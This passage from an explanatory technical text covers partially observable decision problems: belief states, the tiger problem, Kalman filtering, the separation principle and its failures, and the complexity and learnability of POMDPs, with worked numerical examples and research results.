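This construction assumes that the delay is fixed and known to the designer. If the time between observations varies, the controller also needs the elapsed time. Liang and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that sees a brief cue and must enter a passage between 6 and 9 seconds later. They trained every controller on ten images per second. A controller with a GRU, a common type of neural network with memory, succeeded in 92% of trials at that rate but in only 4% at five images per second.

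The network had apparently learned to count images. At the lower rate, the count it had reached in 6 seconds took 12. Giving the network the time elapsed between images hardly helped, and its success rate at the lower rate was 5.3%. The interval had been 0.1 seconds throughout training, so the network had no chance to learn what any other value meant. Liang and colleagues' memory design, which has a built-in rule for how elapsed time changes its contents, succeeded in 96.7% of the trials at the lower rate.

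### What other agents intend

An automated car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb, who may be about to cross or may be waiting for a bus. The pedestrian's position and speed are the same in both cases, but the car should drive differently. The pedestrian's intention belongs in the state because it helps predict what happens next, yet no sensor measures it. As with the biased cart, a longer record of the pedestrian standing still may not distinguish the two cases. The first step into the road does distinguish them, but it may come too late for the car to stop.

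Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of software that recommends items to users. The program can't observe whether a user saw a recommendation, what the user was thinking, or whether the user stopped responding because earlier recommendations were poor. If the user doesn't click, the program can't determine whether they didn't want the item or didn't notice it.

Unlike friction or wear, a person's intentions can depend on what the controller does. A pedestrian may be waiting because the car hasn't slowed down. Predicting the next few seconds would require knowing how the pedestrian responds to the car's speed, and that response is also hidden.

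### Hidden state with perfect sensors

A controller can face hidden state even if its sensors return the complete state, because its training may not have covered every situation it will meet. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that feeds otters in zoos. The robot receives a picture of a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the otter enclosure. It can follow the map or look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

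The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so a standard learning algorithm will teach it to follow the map and never look through the windows. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. The best strategy for new zoos can therefore be worse than following the map in every zoo the robot trained in.

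The map contains the full state, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues call this an "epistemic POMDP", a POMDP that results from the agent's limited knowledge. Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability, given D, that M is the true MDP. Each episode starts with a draw of M from this distribution, and M stays the same until the episode ends. The POMDP's state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. If the agent's prior probabilities are correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return after training.

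The results about hidden state therefore apply here too. In general, the best policy needs memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to be random. Ghosh and colleagues show both with a game where an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the game continues with the same picture until the agent guesses correctly.

Suppose that, for a new picture, the agent considers four labels possible, with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. If it always repeats the most likely label, it has a 19% chance of being wrong forever. An agent with memory can try each label once, from most to least likely, which takes 0.09 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.3 wrong guesses on average. The best memoryless agent chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's own probability. It chooses the most likely label 56%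 of the time and makes 1.56 wrong guesses on average.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on this game, it repeated its mistakes, like the first of these agents. Two modified versions did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after a first mistake and the other by working down its list. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, so the training scores did not reveal the problem.

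Ghosh and colleagues also tried a practical method on four video games from the Procgen benchmark. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 game levels, penalized them for disagreeing, and combined them so that any action favoured by at least one policy remained possible. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the untrained policy's. Ghosh and colleagues describe their method as a crude approximation, since four policies can represent only a few of the possible MDPs.

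The same difficulty arises when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, because no sensor measures how the two differ. However, more varied training reduces the uncertainty about M, whereas more readings from the cart's biased sensor never reveal the cart's position.

### How much performance hidden information costs

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the combined effect of many such problems on D4PG and DMPO, two of the best algorithms of the time. Neither had memory or any other way to handle hidden state. The "easy" version of the test delayed both actions and observations by three steps, added a small amount of noise to them, and gave sensors a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. It also delayed the rewards, added ten useless readings and varied the dimensions of some of the bodies. The table gives D4PG's average scores out of a maximum of 1,000.

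| Simulated task | Nothing added | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that swings up a pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walker | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO's score for the humanoid fell from 788 to 1 in the easy version. Each of the easy problems did little damage on its own, so the losses come from combining them. These losses reflect more than hidden state, since late rewards and useless readings make learning harder without hiding anything. When the researchers varied the delays separately, late observations and late actions did much more harm than late rewards, which in most tasks had to be about 100 steps late before performance dropped significantly.

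The near-perfect scores in the first column also come from observations that omit part of the simulator's internal state. The missing part evidently made little difference to the choice of action, so an observation can be incomplete and still be good enough for control.

In 2021, Meng and colleagues tested whether memory could make up for missing information. They added an LSTM, a type of network with memory, to TD3, a memoryless algorithm for continuous movements. Both the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates their value received one. According to *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances*, they tested the modified algorithm on simulated walking robots after removing part of the state, adding random noise, or deleting some or all of the readings at random. Its advantage over TD3 and other algorithms was especially large when readings were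 missing.

*Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a network with memory to plain TD3 and to a version of TD3 that also receives past observations. Each had to avoid moving obstacles, given either the full state or a reduced set of observations. Neither the network with memory nor the past observations could consistently replace the missing velocities. Successive positions can reveal a velocity, as they do for the cart, but a program still has to learn to extract it.

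Liang and colleagues ran the comparison on a real robot, a Galaxea A1, in 2026. They tested Diffusion Policy and π0.5, a large pretrained model for robot control, each with and without their memory. They trained every method on 50 demonstrations of each task, then tested it in 20 trials. To steep tea, for example, the robot had to lift the infuser out between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds after it entered the water, although the scene hardly changed in that time.

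| Task | Diffusion Policy alone | With memory | π0.5 alone | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping objects | 10% | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Moving a set number of objects | 30% | 75% | 40% | 90% |
| Pouring water | 20% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Steeping tea | 15% | 65% | 25% | 75% |
| Heating in two timed stages | 10% | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 17% | 64% | 26% | 76% |

With 20 trials, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the average gains of 47 and 50 points are much too large to be luck. So current robot models fail at most attempts in tasks like these when they act only on the present observation. Liang and colleagues chose the tasks because they require timing or memory, and the real-robot trials included no other type of memory for comparison.

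Memory matters much less when the current image contains nearly everything the robot needs. On LIBERO, a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects, π0.5 succeeds 96.9% of the time without memory and 98.7% with it. Most of that gain comes from the ten longest tasks, where success rises from 92.4% to 96.9%.

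## Replacing the state with a probability distribution over states

An agent can store its full history of actions and observations, but that record grows at every step. If the agent has a model of its environment, it can keep a belief state instead. A belief state b gives each hidden state s a probability b(s), based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. In an environment with 100 states, the belief is a list of 100 numbers that add up to 1, however long the agent has been running.

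### Updating the belief

After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out its new belief b′. In the notation of the POMDP, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The update computes the new belief from the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The sum over s is the predicted probability that the action has led to s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) favours the states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Engineers call this procedure a Bayes filter.

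Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent knows only that it isn't at the goal. It moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

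| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Belief after a second move east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent has received the same observation every time, yet it is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4. It would probably have reached the goal on the first move if it had started in cell 2, and on the second if it had started in cell 1.

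### Why the belief can stand in for the history

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief b. The expected reward for any action a is then the same after both, because it equals Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The probability of each next observation is also the same, since it depends only on b, a and the model. If the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation in both cases, the formula gives the same new belief, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Any plan the agent follows from that point therefore does equally well on average after either history. Statisticians call a summary of the history with this property a sufficient statistic.

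Beliefs therefore have the Markov property even when observations don't, so the POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions are the same, and the reward for taking action a in belief b is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Each action leads to at most one new belief per possible observation, and the probability of reaching that belief is the probability of the observation. The agent computes its own belief, so it always knows the state of this MDP. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP.

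If the model is correct, this reward function gives the reward the agent will earn on average. The agent may seem to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in a good state, but Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman explain in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that it can't choose its beliefs, because the update formula determines them. When a correct model gives a good state a probability of 0.9, the agent is in that state nine times out of ten.

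### The tiger problem

The best-known example of a POMDP comes from the same paper. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

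Let p be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves p unchanged and only the sound changes it. After two "left" readings, for example, p is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97.

| Readings so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
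|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| One "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two "left" | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| Three "left" | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A "left" reading and a "right" reading cancel out in any order, so a history of a hundred readings reduces to a single number, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings.

The tiger is most likely on the left after either one or two "left" readings, but opening the right-hand door is worth the risk only after two. An agent that remembered only the most probable state would have to treat both cases alike.

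Suppose the agent has heard "left" once and has two actions remaining, with no discounting. If it opens the right-hand door immediately, it gets −6.5 on average. It then doesn't know where the new tiger is, so its best last action is to listen, which brings the total to −7.5.

If it listens first, it pays 1. The second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.745, and the agent can then open the door for an average of 6.68. Otherwise its belief returns to 0.5 and it does best to listen again. The total is

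−1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72

If the agent listened but heard nothing, it would receive −1 and its belief would stay at 0.85. Its best action would then be to listen again, for a total reward of −2. The second reading is therefore worth 5.72 to the agent. The designer did not have to add a curiosity bonus, since the reward for listening is −1 wherever the tiger is. Listening is valuable because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can earn more reward, and the Bellman equation for the belief MDP accounts for this.

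In a simpler method, the agent calculates the value each action would have with full observation, then averages these values over its belief. Cassandra and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so the agent never acts to gain information. In the tiger problem it would still listen, because listening has a smaller expected penalty than guessing, but if it could also wait without penalty, it would wait forever.

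When rounds repeat endlessly and rewards are discounted, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two readings. In a single undiscounted round, a lead of three would be better, with an average reward of 5.2 rather than 4.0. But waiting for that lead makes the round take 5.2 actions on average instead of 3.7, and the agent could spend the extra time on the next round. If listening is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait for a lead of five. At a lead of four, opening the door already has a positive value, about 1.5, but one more reading in the same direction raises it to 5.2.

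### Why the value function is made of straight pieces

A belief MDP has infinitely many states, so a program can't store the value of each one in a table. But the best achievable value, as a function of the belief, has a simple shape when the number of remaining steps is finite.

With one action left in the tiger problem, the value of each choice is a straight line in p. Opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. The best value at each p is the highest of the three lines. Opening the left-hand door is best when p is below 0.1, listening is best between 0.1 and 0.9, and opening the right-hand door is best above 0.9.

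The same reasoning works for longer plans. A policy tree specifies a first action and, for each observation that might follow, the smaller tree to use next. If a tree has expected return V(s) when the hidden state is s, its value in belief b is Σₛ b(s) V(s), which is linear in b. There are finitely many trees of a given length, and the optimal value at each belief is the highest of their values. The optimal value function is therefore piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of straight pieces and bends only upward. If the model uses costs instead of rewards, the function is concave.

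Many trees are not the best choice for any belief. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 two-step trees are best for some range of beliefs. All five begin by listening, because an agent that opens a door first must choose its last action without knowing where the tiger is.

Because the optimal value function is convex over beliefs, a reading can't reduce the expected return of an agent that makes the best use of it, as long as taking the reading doesn't itself reduce the return. Before the reading arrives, the agent can list the beliefs it might lead to, and their average, weighted by probability, is the current belief. By convexity, the average value of those possible beliefs, with the same weights, is at least the value of the current belief.

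A free reading can be worth nothing by itself. With p = 0.5 and one action left, a single free reading moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15. Listening is still the best action at either belief, so the value stays at −1. Two free readings raise the value to 4.7 on average. Two readings together can therefore be worth much more than the sum of their separate values.

Without a time limit, the value function remains convex but may have infinitely many pieces. A program can approximate it to any desired accuracy by planning far enough ahead, but the computation quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. In the discounted tiger problem, the form of the optimal policy stopped changing once Kaelbling and colleagues planned 56 steps ahead.

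### The Kalman filter

A cart can be at infinitely many positions, so its controller generally can't store its belief as a list of probabilities. But if the dynamics and sensors are linear, and the initial belief and the noise are Gaussian (distributed in a bell curve), the belief stays Gaussian. A mean and a variance then describe it completely. With several state variables, the description is a list of means and a matrix of variances and covariances. The Kalman filter is the Bayes filter for this case.

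Suppose a controller estimates a cart's position as 200 centimetres with a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 centimetres). It moves the cart 30 centimetres, which adds an error with a variance of 7. The controller now predicts a position of 230 centimetres with a variance of 9 + 7 = 16. A sensor whose error has a variance of 9 then reads 235 centimetres.

The filter moves its estimate 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64 of the way from the prediction to the reading, so the new estimate is 230 + 0.64 × 5 = 233.2 centimetres. The new variance is 0.36 × 16 = 5.76, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 centimetres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the sensor alone.

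A single bell curve can't represent every kind of uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The mean of that belief would lie between the two, on a floor where the robot almost certainly isn't.

### Estimating first, then controlling

Control engineers often combine linear dynamics and Gaussian noise with a quadratic cost, which penalizes the squares of the errors and of the control signals. With full observation, the best control is a linear function of the state, u = −Kx, where K may change over time. With noisy sensors, the best control is u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is the Kalman filter's estimate of the state and K is the same. This result, called the separation principle, lets the engineer design the estimator and the controller separately, and the controller can use the estimate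 as if it were the true state.

In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) call this strong version certainty equivalence. They use "separation" more broadly, for any problem where the best control depends on the available information only through the estimate.

A problem with a single decision shows why replacing the state with a distribution can work. The state x has mean m and variance v, and the controller chooses u to minimize the average of (x + u)² + u². That average equals (m + u)² + v + u², which is smallest at u = −m/2. If the controller knew x, it would choose u = −x/2, so the same rule applies with m in place of x. The uncertainty adds v to the average regardless of u.

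When a controller makes several decisions, an action could in principle help by making later estimates more accurate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains why this can't happen in the linear-Gaussian case. The control signal is known, so it moves the real state and the estimate by the same amount and cancels out of the estimation error. In the cart example, the final variance would have been 5.76 no matter how far the controller moved the cart.

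The proof is harder than this argument suggests. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, call the result "far from obvious" when time is continuous. Many early authors assumed that the accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on the control, without ruling out that a nonlinear controller might extract more information from the readings. The usual discrete-time models avoid this difficulty, and so does any delay in processing the readings.

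### Where the separation principle fails

Certainty equivalence fails in the tiger problem because an agent that treated the more probable side as the truth would open a door after one reading and lose 6.5 on average. The broader form of separation still holds, because the agent can first compute its belief and then choose an action based on it. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) states this general form, in which the "estimate" is the whole probability distribution.

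Treating the estimate as the truth can also fail when the control affects what the sensors measure. Suppose a sensor reads u × x plus noise, and the controller's estimate of x is 0. A controller that follows the separation principle then sets u = 0, which makes the reading pure noise, although a small nonzero u would have provided information about x. The estimate stays at 0 and the controller never acts, even if x is far from 0.

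*Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that the standard controller isn't optimal in general for sensors of this kind. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) finds cases where it is optimal and cases where it isn't, including some where it is a local maximum of the cost, so small changes to the control would lower the cost. Repeatedly linearizing the system around the latest estimate doesn't help, because this returns to the same controller after one step.

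An action has a dual effect if it changes the later uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published an influential theorem stating that, for linear systems with any type of sensor, certainty equivalence holds for all quadratic costs if and only if the control has no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel showed that the "only if" part is wrong. Their counterexample has a sensor that gives no information at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even ones. The state starts with an average of 0, so a certainty-equivalent controller does nothing at first. Pushing the state away from 0 would make its sign more predictable and the next reading less informative, so doing nothing is also the best way to learn, and certainty equivalence holds despite the dual effect.

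The principle also depends on what each controller knows. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) pointed out that researchers had proved linear control optimal only for a single controller with perfect memory. His counterexample has two controllers. The first sees the starting position exactly and can change it, with a penalty of k² times the square of the distance moved. The second sees the new position through noise with a variance of 1 and doesn't know what the first one saw. It has to estimate the new position, and its penalty is the square of its error.

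Suppose k is very small and the starting positions have a standard deviation of 1/k. The best pair of linear rules then has a total cost of about 1. Witsenhausen's first controller instead moves every positive starting position to 1/k and every negative one to −1/k. These points are so far apart that the second controller can almost always distinguish them, so the first controller's action conveys information to the second, and the total cost falls to about 0.40. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but did not know what it was.

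### From control theory to AI

*Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon* (Sawaki and Ichikawa, 1978) credits Eugene Dynkin with introducing the partially observable process and showing that the state probabilities summarize its history. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) studies how to control such a process with finitely many states and actions. According to Sawaki and Ichikawa, Åström's method of computing the solution was suitable only for two-dimensional problems. A second part, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968), deals with the convexity of the loss function.

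In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), the operations researchers Smallwood and Sondik proved that the value function is piecewise linear and convex, and used this to compute optimal policies. Their example was machine maintenance.

In Sawaki and Ichikawa's version of that example, a machine has two internal components that nobody can inspect. The operator can test a sample of the finished products and count the defective ones. In each period the operator decides whether to repair the machine and how many products to test, so the action includes how much information to gather. Other work of the 1970s extended the theory beyond finite sets of states. Rhenius (1974), in *Incomplete Information in Markovian Decision Models*, and Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, showed how to convert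 much more general models into fully observed ones.

AI researchers had mostly approached missing information through logic, with planners that reason about what an agent knows but assume that the effects of its actions are certain. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought the POMDP to this audience in 1994. They found the existing algorithms very inefficient and developed a faster one, which solved the largest problem they tried, with 23 states, in under half an hour. Also in 1994, Singh and colleagues set state estimation aside as too demanding.

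### What the agent must know in advance

Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as finding the best behaviour "given a complete and correct model". To compute a belief, the agent needs a full list of the possible states, the probabilities in T and O, and a starting belief. To choose an action, it also needs the rewards.

The belief represents uncertainty about the state, but it is calculated as if the model were correct. If the agent's model says listening is 85% accurate when it is really 65% accurate, two agreeing readings still produce a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the indicated side. The tiger is actually there only 78% of the time, so opening the other door has an expected reward of −14.7 instead of 6.7. A modeller can include the unknown accuracy in the hidden state, but then has to supply correct starting probabilities for it.

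The belief, like the rest of the agent, is outside the environment it describes. In the tiger problem, the agent receives a reward of −1 for listening, but updating its belief and planning its next action take no time and don't reduce its reward.

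## How hard planning and learning become without full observation

Planning and learning in a POMDP can be hard for different reasons. Planning means computing a good policy from a model whose probabilities the agent already knows, which can take a lot of computing time and memory. Learning starts without those probabilities, so the main difficulty is that the agent may have to act many times and see what happens, and a faster computer can't make up for too little of this experience.

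### Planning for a fixed number of steps

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared planning with and without full observation. A computer can find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For POMDPs that run for a fixed number of steps, they proved that planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, so a polynomial-time planner for these POMDPs would prove that P = NP.

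Hiding part of the state can make an easy planning problem NP-hard, as a logical puzzle shows. The puzzle uses a formula made of clauses, such as (x or not y) and (y or z) and (not x or not z). The environment picks one clause at random without revealing it to the agent. The agent then sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and earns 1 if its settings make the hidden clause true. If it could see the clause, it would only have to set one variable correctly. Without seeing it, the agent can be certain of the reward only if its settings satisfy every clause, and deciding whether such settings exist is NP-hard in general. The model is still small, with only about 2,000 states for 50 clauses and 20 variables.

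If chance sets every other variable and the agent sees those values, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard. The agent needs a good response to every combination of values that chance might produce.

According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), planning in an MDP takes about K⁴ operations if the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K. For K = 20, that is 160,000 operations. A POMDP planner that considers every history has about a trillion to consider after 20 steps, even with only two actions and two observations. If it instead plans over beliefs and rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 20 million possible beliefs for 20 states and 43 trillion for 100.

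Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty. Computing the best achievable return to within a fixed margin is also PSPACE-hard, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) recounts. Some optimal policies probably can't even be written down in polynomial space. Searching only among policies with short descriptions is easier, but even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*.

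### Planning without a deadline

In 1999 Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that several planning problems without a deadline are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One is whether any policy achieves a discounted return above a given threshold. Some proofs of this kind rely on beliefs that contain probabilities with arbitrarily many digits. A designer can choose the transitions so that these digits act as a computer program's memory, and answering a question about the best policy then requires predicting what the program will eventually do. Even very small systems can have this property. For one with seven hidden states, five possible inputs and no observations, no algorithm can decide for every starting belief whether some sequence of inputs succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

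Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain how much the difficulty of planning depends on the agent's objective. With discounting, a program can still approximate the best return by planning far enough ahead. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the return, and an answer within 0.01 would be accurate enough for most engineering purposes. The threshold question remains undecidable because the best return may equal the threshold exactly, in which case planning any finite number of steps ahead cannot answer it.

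Approximation also fails when the goal is to reach a target eventually, with no discounting. No algorithm can reliably distinguish POMDPs where the best chance of success is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) reports the same result for the average reward over an endless run, even if the agent observes nothing.

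Fijalkow and colleagues found a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can approximate the chance of reaching a target. In this class, an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and the observation. The tiger problem qualifies if the game ends when a door opens, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. So does the problem of an agent that sees the state but doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in. A soda-can robot with an unreliable gauge doesn't qualify, since a search may drain the battery without the gauge showing it.

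Accounting for risk can make planning harder. An agent might judge a policy by its average return in the worst few per cent of cases, a measure called CVaR. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that the discounted threshold problem for CVaR is undecidable if the agent must also guard against uncertainty about the model's probabilities.

### A combination lock

A combination lock, described in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022), is the standard example of a POMDP that is hard to learn. The agent starts in a good state, and at each step exactly one action keeps it there. Any other action moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states produce the same observations until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state and 0 otherwise.

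Suppose the combination consists of 20 choices between two actions. An agent that sees the state notices a wrong choice immediately and then knows that the other action is right. It fails at most 20 times before it opens the lock, and 10 times on average. An agent that doesn't see the state learns from a failure only that this combination is wrong. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so after half a million different attempts it has about a 48% chance of having opened the lock. Doubling the number of choices to 40 raises the maximum number of failures with full observation to 40, and the number of combinations to about a trillion.

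No algorithm can avoid this search, because the observations contain no useful information. In general, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the combination. Planning is trivial, since an agent that has the model can just enter the combination. In the puzzle with the hidden clause, however, the agent knows the whole model and still can't easily compute what to do.

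According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), theorists have responded to this difficulty by focusing on classes of POMDPs whose observations are informative enough to make learning feasible.

### How much a sensor must reveal

A faint clue makes the lock much easier. Suppose a light comes on after each choice, and it is green with probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.4 in the bad one. The agent can try the same first action in 251 episodes and see which colour is more common. Once it has settled the first choice, it can test each later one in the same way. This takes 5,020 episodes in total and gets all 20 choices right about 99% of the time.

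Liu and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if its observations always contain some information of this kind. They arrange the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column for each state and one row for each observation. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if the matrix's S-th largest singular value is at least α at every time step, where S is the number of states and α is greater than 0. When the matrix turns two beliefs into observation probabilities, it multiplies the size of the difference between them by at least this singular value. The value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the light, and would be 1 for a perfect sensor and 0 for a light that doesn't depend on the state.

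The condition concerns beliefs because observations can distinguish every pair of states without distinguishing every pair of beliefs. Suppose one state always gives the reading "low", a second always gives "high", and a third gives each half the time. Each state produces a different mix of readings, but an agent that is equally likely to be in the first or the second gets the same mix as an agent in the third. Distinguishing all beliefs requires at least as many possible observations as states.

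Liu and colleagues' learning algorithm is called OMLE, for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. It keeps a set of candidate models and repeats three steps:

1. From the set, choose the model whose best policy promises the highest return.
2. Follow that policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
3. Keep only the models that explain all the recorded data almost as well as the best-fitting model does.

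The true model very probably stays in the set, so the predicted return is at least as high as the best achievable return. A policy that achieves the predicted return is therefore close to optimal. If the policy falls short, the model must have predicted the wrong observations, and the new data lower its likelihood. On the lock without a light, each failure eliminates one combination, whereas with the light, the colours from a single episode change the likelihood of many combinations.

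The number of episodes OMLE needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and time steps and in 1/α. It also grows as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many episodes. Some dependence on α is unavoidable. If the light were green with probability 0.51 in the good state and 0.49 in the bad one, testing one choice at a time would take about half a million episodes, which is no better than guessing combinations.

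The condition also has a multi-step version, which allows more states than observations. It requires the next m observations, together with the actions between them, to distinguish any two beliefs. For example, a position sensor on a cart needs two readings to reveal the cart's velocity. The amount of data needed to learn then includes a factor that grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it. If the lock reveals nothing until the last step, m is the length of the whole episode, so the data needed again grows exponentially with that length.

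OMLE needs less experience but more computation. Its first step searches over models and policies together, and a simple implementation takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO, where H is the number of time steps and S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations. For the 20-choice lock with a light, that expression is already about 250.

The guarantee also applies only to episodes of fixed length. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) study agents that run indefinitely, which usually rely on an accurate model to keep their beliefs accurate. They prove that a model that fits enough data nearly as well as the true model must also have nearly the right probabilities, even in some cases with more states than observations. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the agent keep trying every action and returning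 to every state. A robot that can break permanently doesn't meet the second requirement. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs such an accurate model for good control over an endless run.

### Faster planning with informative sensors

Golowich and colleagues showed that informative observations also make planning easier. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the resulting observation probabilities differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do, where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. (This γ isn't the discount factor.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. γ-observability is nearly the same condition as weakly revealing, but measures distance differently.

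For a fixed γ, their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, n³ is 10⁹, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The algorithm considers only recent history because older information soon stops mattering. If two agents start with different beliefs but then take the same actions and receive the same observations, their beliefs converge exponentially fast on average. But the proven rate is slow. With ten states and γ = 1/2, it takes 108 steps to guarantee an average difference below 0.01, and with two actions and two observations there are about 10⁶⁵ histories of that length. The theorem alone therefore doesn't make planning practical, though beliefs may converge much faster in a particular problem.

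A polynomial-time algorithm for all observable POMDPs is unlikely, because it would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under the same assumption, planning can take exponential time if the sensor distinguishes every pair of states but not every pair of beliefs.

In a second paper, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), Golowich and colleagues extended the result to learning, with quasi-polynomial bounds on both computation and experience. Their program treats a window of recent actions and observations as the state of an MDP. To explore, it searches for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined to give those of any other policy. Together, these policies visit every hidden state that the agent can reach, although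 the program does not identify which state it is visiting.

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. The example with three states and two readings meets this condition with ρ = 1/2. The rule guesses the first or third state with equal probability when the reading is "low", and the second or third with equal probability when it is "high".

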